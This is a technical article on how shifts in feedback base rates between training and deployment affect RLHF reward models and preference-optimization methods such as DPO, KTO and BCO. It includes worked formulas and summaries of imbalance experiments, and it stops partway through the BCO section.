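# When feedback base rates at deployment differ from those in training data

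## Base rates, label shift and what a model learns from feedback

A base rate is the share of cases in a population that carry a given label. In language model training, the label is usually a judgment of whether a response is acceptable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect many such judgments and use them to train a model to produce more of what people approve of. The share of approvals in the collected data depends on which model wrote the responses, who judged them and what the prompts asked for. All of these can change once the model is in use, and the base rate then changes too. How much this matters depends on the form of the feedback and on how the developer uses the resulting scores. Some uses don't depend on the base rate at all, while in others a change in the base rate can make a previously correct decision wrong.

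### From judgements to a trained model

In pairwise feedback, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reproduces an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, in which a paid annotator talks with a model and chooses between two replies. Ordinary users have been given the same choice in ChatGPT. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer one reply, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one, but most developers discard the strength and keep only the labels "chosen" and "rejected".

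Binary feedback is a verdict on one response, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, rather than a comparison of two. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the training method of that name, describes this kind of data as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences.

To turn pairwise choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

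$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73 and a lead of 2 about 0.88. A reward model is a model that learns these scores from feedback; typically it is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training minimises the average of

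$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing here, as Lambert points out. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that with enough comparisons the learned scores approach the true ones, but only up to such a constant. Zero on this scale therefore has no meaning.

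In pairwise data, the one label with a base rate is the winner's position, first or second. Showing the two responses in random order fixes that rate at one half. The label doesn't record whether either response is acceptable, since one wins even when both are useless or both are excellent. A model that fails nine times in ten can therefore produce preference data with the same label proportions as a model that succeeds nine times in ten.

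The share of acceptable responses does affect what the pairs contain. If a fraction $a$ of responses is acceptable and the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, then a fraction $2a(1-a)$ of pairs contains one acceptable and one unacceptable response. That is half the pairs when $a$ is 50%, and fewer than a tenth when $a$ is 95%. In the rest, both responses are acceptable or both are unacceptable, and judges find it harder to choose between responses of similar quality. In a worked example by Sun and colleagues, with normally distributed quality and annotators of constant skill, a tenfold increase in the variance of quality raises the share of correct labels from about 67% to about 84%. So a very good model yields noisier preference data than a mediocre one with more varied output, though counting the labels would not reveal this.

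Binary feedback works differently. The developer trains a classifier to output a probability $s$ that a response is acceptable, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$-\big[v \log s + (1-v)\log(1-s)\big], \qquad s = \sigma\big(w(x,y)\big)$$

where $v$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and $w$ is the log-odds, the logarithm of $s/(1-s)$. Here zero does mean something: a response with $w=0$ has an even chance of being acceptable. Bayes' rule shows what a perfectly trained classifier puts into $w$. If a share $p$ of the training data is acceptable,

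$$w(x,y) = \log\frac{P(x,y \mid v=1)}{P(x,y \mid v=0)} + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term is the evidence in the prompt and response, and the second is the base rate. A response that gives no evidence either way gets a score equal to the base rate. The classifier has to learn the proportion of approvals in its training data to fit the verdicts, so this needs no separate training objective.

Sun and colleagues also train classifiers of this kind on pairwise data. They split each pair into a winner with label 1 and a loser with label 0, so the base rate is one half, and they use the log-odds as the reward. A score of 0.6 then estimates the chance of winning a comparison, not a 60% chance of being acceptable, although the architecture and the loss are the same.

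What remains is to train the language model itself. In this setting it goes by the name of the policy, a rule $\pi$ that gives each response a probability for each prompt. Developers look for the policy that earns the highest average reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy and the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The problem has an exact solution:

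$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \times \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The reward scales each response's starting probability up or down, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for one prompt add up to one. When $\beta$ is small, the reward affects the result more than the starting probability does.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this equation round to express the reward through the policy. Let $\rho^*(x,y)$ be the factor by which the optimal policy has raised or lowered a response's probability, that is, its probability under $\pi^*$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Then

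$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first part is the implicit reward. The second is hopeless to compute, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses in a pair and so vanishes from the Bradley-Terry difference. The loss that results, for direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model:

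$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(x,y_c) - \beta \log \rho(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the same factor for the policy in training, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs.

### What changes between training and use

"The base rate has changed" is an incomplete description of what happened. Statisticians classify such changes by what stays the same.

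Under label shift, the labels become more or less common while the cases within each label keep the same distribution. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, but more people have it, and a classifier that learned the base rate in its training data probably underestimates how many.

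Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while the chance of each label for a given input stays the same. It is the milder problem, since a classifier that has learned those chances correctly needs no change. An imperfect classifier can still do badly if the new inputs are ones it handles poorly, as *Shift Happens* (2021) notes. Mistaking label shift for covariate shift also leads to bad predictions. Lipton and colleagues imagine a classifier whose only input is whether a patient has a cough. During an epidemic, a cough becomes much stronger evidence of pneumonia, but a doctor who assumed covariate shift would keep using the old probability.

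Conditional shift is a change in the label that a given input receives. *Shift Happens* uses the term "concept shift" for a closely related category.

A change in the share of acceptable responses is label shift only if the proportions of good and bad responses change while the kinds of response within each group stay the same. A feedback button that users click more readily to complain than to praise would cause label shift, provided that the decision to click depends only on the verdict. A change in task mix, the shares of different kinds of request, is usually covariate shift. For example, users request more code and fewer poems, and the overall acceptable share changes even though judges apply the same standards to each. A change in annotator mix, the shares of different groups of judges, is usually conditional shift, because the new judges give the same response a different verdict.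 Conditional shift can also happen when the judges stay the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) models a judge's preferences as dependent on the judge's state during annotation, so the same pair can get different labels, and a reward model fitted to the data learns a blend of these preferences. If the effects of state are independent and average out around a stable preference, the blend is only noisy. If they consistently favor one direction, more data will not remove the bias.

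Real changes mix these types, and the most common change, an improving policy, fits label shift badly. Training is meant to improve the policy, so the share of acceptable responses in deployment ought to differ from the share in the training data. But label shift assumes that only the proportions of good and bad responses change, while an improving policy also changes the responses themselves.

Suppose that out of 100 responses, 25 are rude and all of those are unacceptable, while 75 are polite and 50 of those are acceptable. The base rate is 50%, and a classifier that can detect only rudeness gives a polite response a score of 50/75, or 0.67. Training then eliminates the rude responses, and the policy answers everything in its usual polite way, so two thirds of its responses are now acceptable. The correct score for a polite response is still 0.67, because the polite responses haven't changed.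 Someone who saw the base rate rise from 50% to 67% and assumed label shift would wrongly raise the score to 0.80, using the formula in the next part of this section. Label shift requires the mix of responses within each class to stay the same, but the unacceptable responses used to be half rude and half polite and are now all polite.

The reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats policies' tendency to over-exploit a reward model as a distribution shift. The reward model learns from the starting policy's responses but then has to score a policy that drifts further from them, so the paper's method retrains the reward model along the way. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the resulting error. With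 rewards between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's average reward is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training data, times a coefficient that equals 1 when the training and current distributions match and grows as they diverge. If the error is 0.1 and the coefficient is 3, the average reward could be off by up to 0.3. The coefficient is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in policy, so the effects of a new task mix and an improved policy can compound. This is a worst-case bound, not a measurement of error in practice, but it correctly traces the problem to responses that were rare when the reward model was trained and are common now. For deployed systems, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores and the rejection rate, and checking high-scoring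 responses independently.

### Correcting a score for a new base rate

Where label shift does hold, the correction is simple. Write Bayes' rule in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its opposite. For a classifier trained where a share $p$ of responses is acceptable,

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{P(x,y\mid v=1)}{P(x,y\mid v=0)} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

In use the acceptable share is $q$. Label shift means that the first factor on the right, the evidence, is the same as before. The corrected score $s'$ therefore satisfies the same equation with $q$ in place of $p$, and dividing one equation by the other removes the evidence altogether:

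$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}$$

The posterior odds are multiplied by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, write the correction in this multiplicative form for medical classifiers, whose developers often train them on deliberately balanced data and then send them into clinics where the disease is rare. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives the equivalent in probabilities and credits it to a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues:

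$$s' = \frac{\frac{q}{p}\,s}{\frac{q}{p}\,s + \frac{1-q}{1-p}\,(1-s)}$$

If a classifier gives a response a score of 0.7 in data where 50% of responses are acceptable, the response's odds of being acceptable are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. In a setting where only 20% of responses are acceptable, the prior odds fall from 1 to 0.25. The response's odds then fall to 0.58, and its score becomes 0.58/1.58, or about 0.37. A rule that accepts anything above 0.5 would have accepted this response in the first setting but should reject it in the second.

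Counting gives the same answer. Of every 100 training responses with a score of 0.7, 70 are acceptable and 30 are not. When the base rate falls from 50% to 20%, acceptable responses become 0.4 times as common and unacceptable ones 1.6 times as common. That leaves 28 acceptable responses and 48 unacceptable ones, so the corrected score is 28/76, or about 0.37. The factors 0.4 and 1.6 are importance weights, which make the training data resemble the deployment data when applied to training examples. A developer can instead leave the scores alone and move the threshold to 0.8, above which a response is more likely to be acceptable than not.

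The formula needs a value for $q$. If $q$ is known, this is the textbook problem of changing base rates, as Lipton and colleagues remark. Estimating $q$ from unlabelled data is a separate and harder problem. The formula also needs calibrated scores, meaning that 70% of responses scored 0.7 are acceptable. Classifiers are often over-confident, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), and the correction does not remove this error. If the classifier gives 0.9 to a response that should score 0.7, the corrected score is 0.69 instead of 0.37, and the response is still accepted.

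The new base rate alone does not determine the new scores. Tasche, who works on credit risk, shows that several transformations can bring the average score into line with a target rate. One of them multiplies every probability by the same factor and caps the result at 1. Each transformation corresponds to a different assumption about the kind of shift that took place. The odds formula is the right one under label shift, but in the example of rude and polite responses above, it makes a correct score worse.

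### When the base rate cancels

In log-odds the whole correction is one addition:

$$w'(x,y) = w(x,y) + c, \qquad c = \log\frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}$$

For the move from 50% to 20%, $c$ is about −1.39 for every response. Two responses to the same prompt with scores of 0.7 and 0.4 have log-odds of 0.85 and −0.41, a difference of 1.25. After the correction, the scores are 0.37 and 0.14, but the log-odds still differ by 1.25. A system that generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one therefore makes the same choice as before.

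The optimal policy does not change either. With log-odds as the reward, the constant multiplies every term $\exp(r/\beta)$ and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $\exp(c/\beta)$, which cancels. If the starting model gives the two responses above equal probability and $\beta$ is 1, the optimal policy produces them 78% and 22% of the time at either base rate. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences under Bradley-Terry and the same optimal policy. The constant can therefore vary from prompt to prompt without changing the preferences or the policy, as long as each comparison is between responses to the same prompt.

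This covers much of ordinary practice, and it explains why a change in the share of acceptable responses can be harmless to a method that looks vulnerable to it. The clearest exception is a threshold. A rule such as "show the answer if it scores above 0.5" compares a response with a fixed number, so the constant does not cancel. Thresholding DPO's implicit reward does not solve the problem, because that reward omits the unknown term $\beta \log Z(x)$ and so has no point on its scale that separates acceptable from unacceptable responses.

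Adding the same constant to every response's log-odds preserves rankings across prompts. Tasche makes this point using the area under the curve, the chance that a random acceptable case outscores a random unacceptable one, which the label-shift correction leaves unchanged. Comparisons across prompts fail when the base rate changes for some tasks but not others. Suppose a coding answer scores 0.7 and a poem scores 0.6, and the acceptable share falls from 50% to 20% for code alone. The coding answer's corrected score is 0.37, so it should rank below the poem. Anyone who selects the top tenth of all logged responses for further training by uncorrected score would pick too much code.

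The cancellation also fails if the reward is the probability itself instead of its log-odds, an appealing choice because a probability is bounded and easy to read. A change in base rate then weakens the optimal policy's preference for the better response in some cases and strengthens it in others. For the same two responses, with equal starting probabilities and $\beta$ at 0.1, rewards of 0.7 and 0.4 lead the policy to produce the better response 95% of the time. At the new base rate, the rewards are 0.37 and 0.14, so the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.23 and the policy produces the better response 91% of the time. If the rewards are instead 0.99 and 0.90, they become 0.96 and 0.69, which triples the gap and raises the better response's share from 71% to 94%.

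*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) identifies the same weakness in reward models trained on pairs. Their scores contain an arbitrary term for each prompt, and the result depends on that term after any non-linear transformation of the reward, such as $\log \sigma(r)$. The paper proposes subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt before transforming.

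Some training methods build a non-linear step of this sort into the loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues measure each response's reward against a reference point and pass the difference through a logistic curve. They prove that if the reference point is fixed, adding a term that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes the values the curve assigns to responses, but not the preferences or the optimal policy. Their method learns from binary verdicts on one response at a time, so the loss has no second response to cancel the term.

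## KTO: training when almost all the feedback is of one kind

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a policy directly on binary feedback, so the share of approvals in the data affects what the model learns. Ethayarajh and colleagues named the method after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, they care less about each further step from that point, and a loss usually weighs more than an equal gain. KTO copies the first two of these features and makes the third optional.

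### The loss, term by term

The first ingredient is the implicit reward, here without its scaling factor:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \rho(x,y)$$

As before, $\rho$ is the factor by which training has changed the response's probability. The reward is zero when training starts, positive if the response has become more likely, and negative if it has become less likely.

The reference point $z_0$ is the average implicit reward over responses that the policy itself would write, which equals the KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. KTO compares each response with this average and passes the difference through the logistic function:

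$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the response was approved} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if it was rejected} \end{cases}$$

The loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for approved ("desirable") examples and $\lambda_U$ for rejected ("undesirable") ones. Both weights are 1 by default, so the standard version has no loss aversion. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward of 10 and a reference point of 2, the logistic function returns 0.69. The loss is then 0.31 if the judge approved the response and 0.69 if the judge rejected it.

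Training follows the gradient, which raises the log-probability of approved responses and lowers that of rejected ones. Writing $z$ for $r_\theta - z_0$, the strength of the push is

$$\lambda_y\,\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)$$

This is largest at $z=0$ and shrinks in both directions, falling to 7% of its maximum when $\beta z$ is 4 or −4. Ethayarajh and colleagues see an advantage in this, because an approved response with a very negative reward may be mislabeled, and KTO mostly ignores it. They acknowledge the drawback that KTO can also ignore examples that are hard but correct.

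Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the policy at every step, which is slow. KTO instead estimates it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the next prompt's response. It averages the log ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. Matched pairs would give a poor estimate because people often picked those responses as notably good or bad, and their rewards are therefore extreme. No gradient flows through the estimate, so it only determines how quickly examples saturate.

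A skewed batch also skews this estimate. The policy may learn to make rejected text less likely whatever the prompt, and Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the estimate can then be too low. If nearly every response in the batch was rejected, the estimate will probably be zero most of the time. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fault in BCO, a related method that sets its reference point by averaging the rewards of approved and rejected responses. When one class dominates the batch, the reference point drifts towards that class. Ma, Zhao and colleagues instead keep a separate running average for each class and use the midpoint.

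### What the class weights do

For a dataset with $n_D$ approvals and $n_U$ rejections, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that satisfy

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\, n_D}{\lambda_U\, n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

With one approval for every ten rejections, the rejection weight $\lambda_U$ stays at 1 and the approval weight $\lambda_D$ should lie between 10 and 15. The KTO paper's experiment that dropped 90% of the approvals from a balanced dataset used a $\lambda_D$ of 13.33, which makes the weighted ratio of approvals to rejections 4 to 3.

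The gradient shows why this works. Suppose that judges approve a given response in a fraction $p$ of the verdicts on it. The approved and rejected copies have the same $z$, so the net push on the response is proportional to

$$p\,\lambda_D - (1-p)\,\lambda_U$$

KTO therefore makes the response more likely only if its approval rate $p$ exceeds $\lambda_U/(\lambda_D+\lambda_U)$. This threshold is 50% with equal weights and 7% with a $\lambda_D$ of 13.33.

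Randomly discarding 90% of all approvals leaves a response that had 60 approvals and 40 rejections with 6 approvals and 40 rejections, an approval rate of 13%. With equal weights, KTO would now push the response down, although most judges liked it. With the weight of 13.33 on approvals, KTO still pushes it up. A response that started with 40 approvals and 60 rejections drops to a 6% approval rate, and KTO pushes it down under either setting. The class weight is an importance weight. When approvals are missing at random, it corrects for their loss on average, but it can't restore the information in the discarded examples.

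The range from 1 to 1.5 is an empirical finding and not a very firm one. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best on imbalanced samples from three public datasets (SHP, Anthropic-HH and OpenAssistant), but 1 to 1 worked best on a fourth, UltraFeedback. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad responses matters more than producing good ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a ratio below 1 may be better.

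They also varied $\lambda_D$ on UltraFeedback data with equal numbers of approvals and rejections, which gives some idea of how much a wrong ratio hurts performance. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Weighted ratio of approvals to rejections | GSM8K (%) | BBH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
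| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| Before KTO | 39.0 | 46.3 |

At a ratio of 0.5, the model did much worse on BBH than before KTO training. Even at 1.33, well inside the recommended range, its score fell by seven points. Its scores on a general knowledge benchmark and a coding benchmark changed by only about two points.

### Discarding up to 90% of the approvals

The 2024 experiments used models that are small and old by current standards. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO benefited from data that came from preference pairs. They split each pair into a desirable example (the winner) and an undesirable one (the loser), then randomly discarded increasing shares of the desirable examples before training Llama-7B. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the responses that supervised fine-tuning would have used as targets. After they discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples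 and adjusted the loss weights, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs.

This result is evidence that KTO tolerates skewed data, but DPO was a weak baseline at this size. In the same paper's comparison of earlier alignment methods, including DPO, models of up to 7 billion parameters gained virtually nothing over supervised fine-tuning alone. With the full dataset, KTO without prior fine-tuning also significantly outperformed DPO on Llama-7B.

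The second experiment trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant with only one response per prompt, which removed every pair and 72% of the data. The model won 63.1% of comparisons against the fine-tuning targets, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a 90% interval of nearly four points either way, so the reduced version's lead over DPO could be chance. Human judges did find a significant advantage over DPO for KTO on all the data, at 72.9% against 62.1%, but they did not judge the reduced version. The experiment shows that KTO doesn't need pairs, but it provides little evidence about imbalance because it did not deliberately remove one kind of verdict.

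### Removing 99% of one class

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, tested an imbalance ten times larger. They split the roughly 170,000 preference pairs of Anthropic-HH into approved and rejected responses and made two datasets. One contained all the rejections and 1% of the approvals (about 1,700), and the other contained all the approvals and 1% of the rejections. They trained Pythia-6.9B on each, weighting the scarce class by a factor of 100 to restore a 1 to 1 ratio, and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 compare the trained models' responses with the dataset's preferred responses.

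KTO's win rate was 48.33% when only 1% of the undesired responses were left in the training data, and 22.56% when only 1% of the desired responses were left. In the second case, the model also produced many duplicate and meaningless tokens.

The rival method in the paper, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), initially did even worse. PRO comes from a rearrangement of the DPO loss into two parts. The first pushes each response's log-probability up or down according to its verdict. The second is a penalty that is smallest when the response's probability, relative to the starting model, has changed as much as that of the responses nobody labelled, and it grows with any departure in either direction. A coefficient $\alpha$ controls the strength of the penalty. At the default setting of 2.5, PRO won 5.57% of comparisons when approvals were scarce. Raising $\alpha$ changed the outcome completely:

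| Method | Win rate with 1% of desired left (%) | Win rate with 1% of undesired left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 22.56 | 48.33 |
| PRO, $\alpha = 2.5$ | 5.57 | 48.87 |
| PRO, $\alpha = 10$ | 35.24 | 50.64 |
| PRO, $\alpha = 17.5$ | 57.21 | 47.83 |
| PRO, $\alpha = 25$ | 52.02 | 47.94 |

With scarce approvals, PRO's best win rate was 57.21%, higher than the 53.37% it reached on the full dataset. This doesn't show that discarding approvals helps, because 57.21% is the best of four settings, while Guo and colleagues chose the full-data value of $\alpha$ to match another version of their method, not to maximize the win rate. KTO got no comparable adjustment. It has no $\alpha$, and the paper reports no attempt at other class weights, such as the 4 to 3 ratio that worked in 2024.

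The two sets of experiments therefore don't conflict, but because they differ in base model, data and weighted ratio, they also don't show where between 90% and 99% KTO breaks down. The collapse is more surprising because Guo and colleagues had fine-tuned Pythia on the preferred responses in Anthropic-HH before running KTO. The model had already learned to imitate approved text when it began training with almost no approvals.

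A similar asymmetry appears in diffusion language models, which fill in a masked sequence over several steps instead of writing from left to right. This makes the exact probability of a response impractical to compute, so Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, replaced it with an estimate of a lower bound on its logarithm, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), and called the method ELBO-KTO. They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct on a dataset of about 13,500 verdicts, removed increasing shares of one class, and set the weights to a ratio of 1 to 1 each time. Removing examples of either class lowered the win rate, but removing approvals lowered it much more. ELBO-KTO also uses the mean reward of the batch as its reference point, which is exposed to the drift that Ma and colleagues describe. But that drift should affect whichever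 class is scarce, so it doesn't explain why approvals matter more.

Rebalancing sometimes has no effect. Arcan (2026), in *From Baselines to Preferences*, trained models to assign interview transcripts to four categories of anxiety and depression symptoms. Balancing the classes improved DPO and another preference method considerably, but KTO's score stayed at 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average recall was 0.25, which is what a classifier gets on four categories by giving the same answer every time. This is weak evidence about feedback base rates, because the balanced classes appear to be the symptom categories, not approvals and rejections, and KTO's identical scores in every configuration suggest that training failed for some other reason.

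### Why scarce approvals hurt more

Batch size is part of the explanation. Guo and colleagues trained KTO and PRO in batches of 64. If batches are random and there is one approval per hundred rejections, about 53% of batches contain no approvals. The class weight can't help in those batches because there are no approvals to weight, and KTO only pushes probabilities down. With one rejection per hundred approvals, about half the batches contain only approvals. Training on those resembles ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which is safe. When Ethayarajh and colleagues ran KTO on approvals alone, it did about as well as supervised fine-tuning or slightly better, with average benchmark scores of 29.6 and 31.1 at two settings of $\beta$, against 29.7 for supervised fine-tuning.

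Pushing down is riskier for a mathematical reason that Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, work out. Their target is the starting model's distribution, reweighted by each response's chance of being acceptable. To approach it from approvals, one maximizes the average log-probability of approved responses. That has a natural limit, because probabilities can't add up to more than one. To approach the same target from rejections, they replace the chance of being acceptable with one minus the chance of being unacceptable. The objective to maximize becomes

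$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{b(x)}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

where $b(x)$ is the share of the starting model's responses to the prompt that are unacceptable. Without the second term there is no maximum. The log-probability of a rejected response can fall forever, and nothing controls where the freed probability goes. It may go to better answers or to gibberish. The KL term prevents this, since it grows without limit if the policy abandons anything that the starting model would have written.

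The base rate in this formula is the starting model's true failure rate, not the share of rejections in the dataset. The KL term needs a weight of 1.25 if 80% of the starting model's responses are bad, and a weight of 5 if 20% are bad. Discarding approvals from the data doesn't change these weights. In practice, Abdolmaleki and colleagues use a single tuned constant for all prompts and report stable learning from rejections alone when the constant is high enough.

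KTO has no such term. Its reference point is a KL divergence, but no gradient flows through it, so only approvals push a response's probability up. Rejections push it down, and the only limit on that push is the saturation of the loss, which comes late. With the $\beta$ of 0.03 that Guo and colleagues used and a reference point of zero, the push falls to 7% of its initial strength once the response's log-probability has dropped by 133. For a 200-token response, that drop amounts to roughly halving the probability of every token.

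The success of PRO at a higher $\alpha$ fits this account. The scarce approvals were the same 1,700 examples at every setting, so what the model lacked was something to hold it in place. Guo and colleagues themselves only hypothesize that the collapse was overoptimization, in which training moves the policy further than the data can justify. Their first remedy, raising $\beta$ by a factor of ten and then a hundred, failed. They explain this from the form of the penalty. Relative to the push from the verdict, its pull back towards the starting model is proportional to

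$$\alpha\,\big(\sigma(\beta \log\rho) - \tfrac12\big)$$

when the unlabelled responses have barely changed. The bracket never exceeds one half, so a larger $\beta$ makes the pull reach its ceiling sooner, while only a larger $\alpha$ raises the ceiling.

A second conjecture is that saturation in the other direction hurts KTO. Even on the full dataset, with $\beta$ at 0.1, Guo and colleagues found that KTO's responses lengthened from 113.6 to 235.6 during training while the win rate fell by 6.64 points. They suggest that earlier updates make some approved responses so unlikely that KTO barely learns from them when they come up. If so, the problem should be worse when approvals are scarce, because more rejections come between one approval and the next. Suppose an approved response's log-probability has fallen by 200 before training reaches it. At a $\beta$ of 0.03, its push is about 1% of the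 maximum, and a class weight of 100 only restores it to that of one ordinary example. Nobody has measured how often this happens. In ablations by Ethayarajh and colleagues, replacing KTO's curve with one that does not saturate in this direction lowered scores by 11 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH.

Jindal and colleagues attribute their result to "gain sensitivity", a term from the KTO paper, but the term only describes the pattern and doesn't explain it. Ethayarajh and colleagues guess that most benchmarks reward good outputs more than they punish bad ones. If so, some of the asymmetry may come from the benchmarks. A benchmark that counted only toxic or dangerous outputs might show a smaller or reversed gap, but none of these imbalance experiments used one.

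*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues the opposite, that rejections carry more information than approvals. Its reasoning is that a rejection decisively excludes a region of possible responses, while an approval only weakly indicates one good point among infinitely many. It also claims that KTO's asymmetric weights implicitly reflect this. That claim is wrong about KTO in practice, because the default weights are equal and the recommended range favors approvals. The argument about information is more plausible for explicit rules such as "do not fabricate citations". A thumbs-down on one response doesn't identify which rule the response broke, so it leaves unclear which region the policy should avoid.

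### When the share changes after training

These results support a narrower claim than KTO's robustness to changes in the base rate. In every imbalance experiment with KTO or PRO, the researchers created the skew themselves, knew its exact size and set the weights to match. They then tested the model against a fixed standard. None of them trained a model at one approval share and tested it at another.

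A deployed KTO-trained model generates text without using the class weights or computing a score, so its answers don't change if users merely become more willing to click thumbs-down. That shift is harmless, but a change in users' standards may make the same answers wrong. At a weighted ratio of 4 to 3, KTO raises the probability of any response that more than 43% of judges would approve in a balanced sample. If the old judges approved a response 45% of the time and new users approve it only 30% of the time, training pushed it in the wrong direction for the new users.

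The base rate matters more directly when a developer trains again on feedback from deployment. Suppose the first dataset had one approval per ten rejections, the developer set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, and the next dataset has one approval per two rejections. If the developer keeps that weight, the weighted ratio rises to 6.7, far above the recommended range, and KTO promotes responses that users reject nine times out of ten.

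Recomputing the weights from the new counts is the right fix if only users' clicking habits have changed, but it is much less clearly right if the model has improved. Suppose 90% of responses now earn approval and these verdicts are representative. A weighted ratio of 4 to 3 then requires a $\lambda_U$ of 6.75 with $\lambda_D$ at 1, which puts the threshold at 87%. KTO would make a response less likely even if 85% of users approve of it. That may be what a developer wants, since better answers exist, or it may penalize good answers for being slightly below average. The counts are the same whether the users' habits or the model changed, so a developer has to find out why the share of approvals rose before choosing the weights.

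## BCO: when approvals and complaints come from different tasks

An assistant that writes well and codes badly gets most of its thumbs-up on writing prompts and most of its thumbs-down on coding prompts. Training on this feedback can teach a model which task people complain about, but much less about which answers to that task are better. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with BCO, a method that trains on binary feedback and weights complaints differently depending on the prompt.

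Suppose that users give 500 approvals, 400 of them on writing and 100 on coding, and 500 complaints, 100 on writing and 400 on coding. The evidence that a classifier extracts from a prompt $x$ and response $y$ splits into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(x,y\mid v=1)}{P(x,y\mid v=0)} = \log\frac{P(x\mid v=1)}{P(x\mid v=0)} + \log\frac{P(y\mid x,v=1)}{P(y\mid x,v=0)}$$

The first part depends only on the prompt. It is $\log 4$, or 1.39, for every writing prompt and −1.39 for every coding prompt. The second part separates better answers to a prompt from worse ones. Only the second part is useful for training a policy, because a policy controls the answer but not the prompt. The first part would cancel in pairwise data, but it stays in binary data.

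### From pairs to single verdicts

BCO treats the policy as a classifier. It takes the implicit reward $r = \beta\log\rho$, subtracts an offset $\delta$, and uses the result as the log-odds that a response is acceptable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{approved}}\big[-\log\sigma(r-\delta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}\big[-\log\sigma(\delta-r)\big]$$

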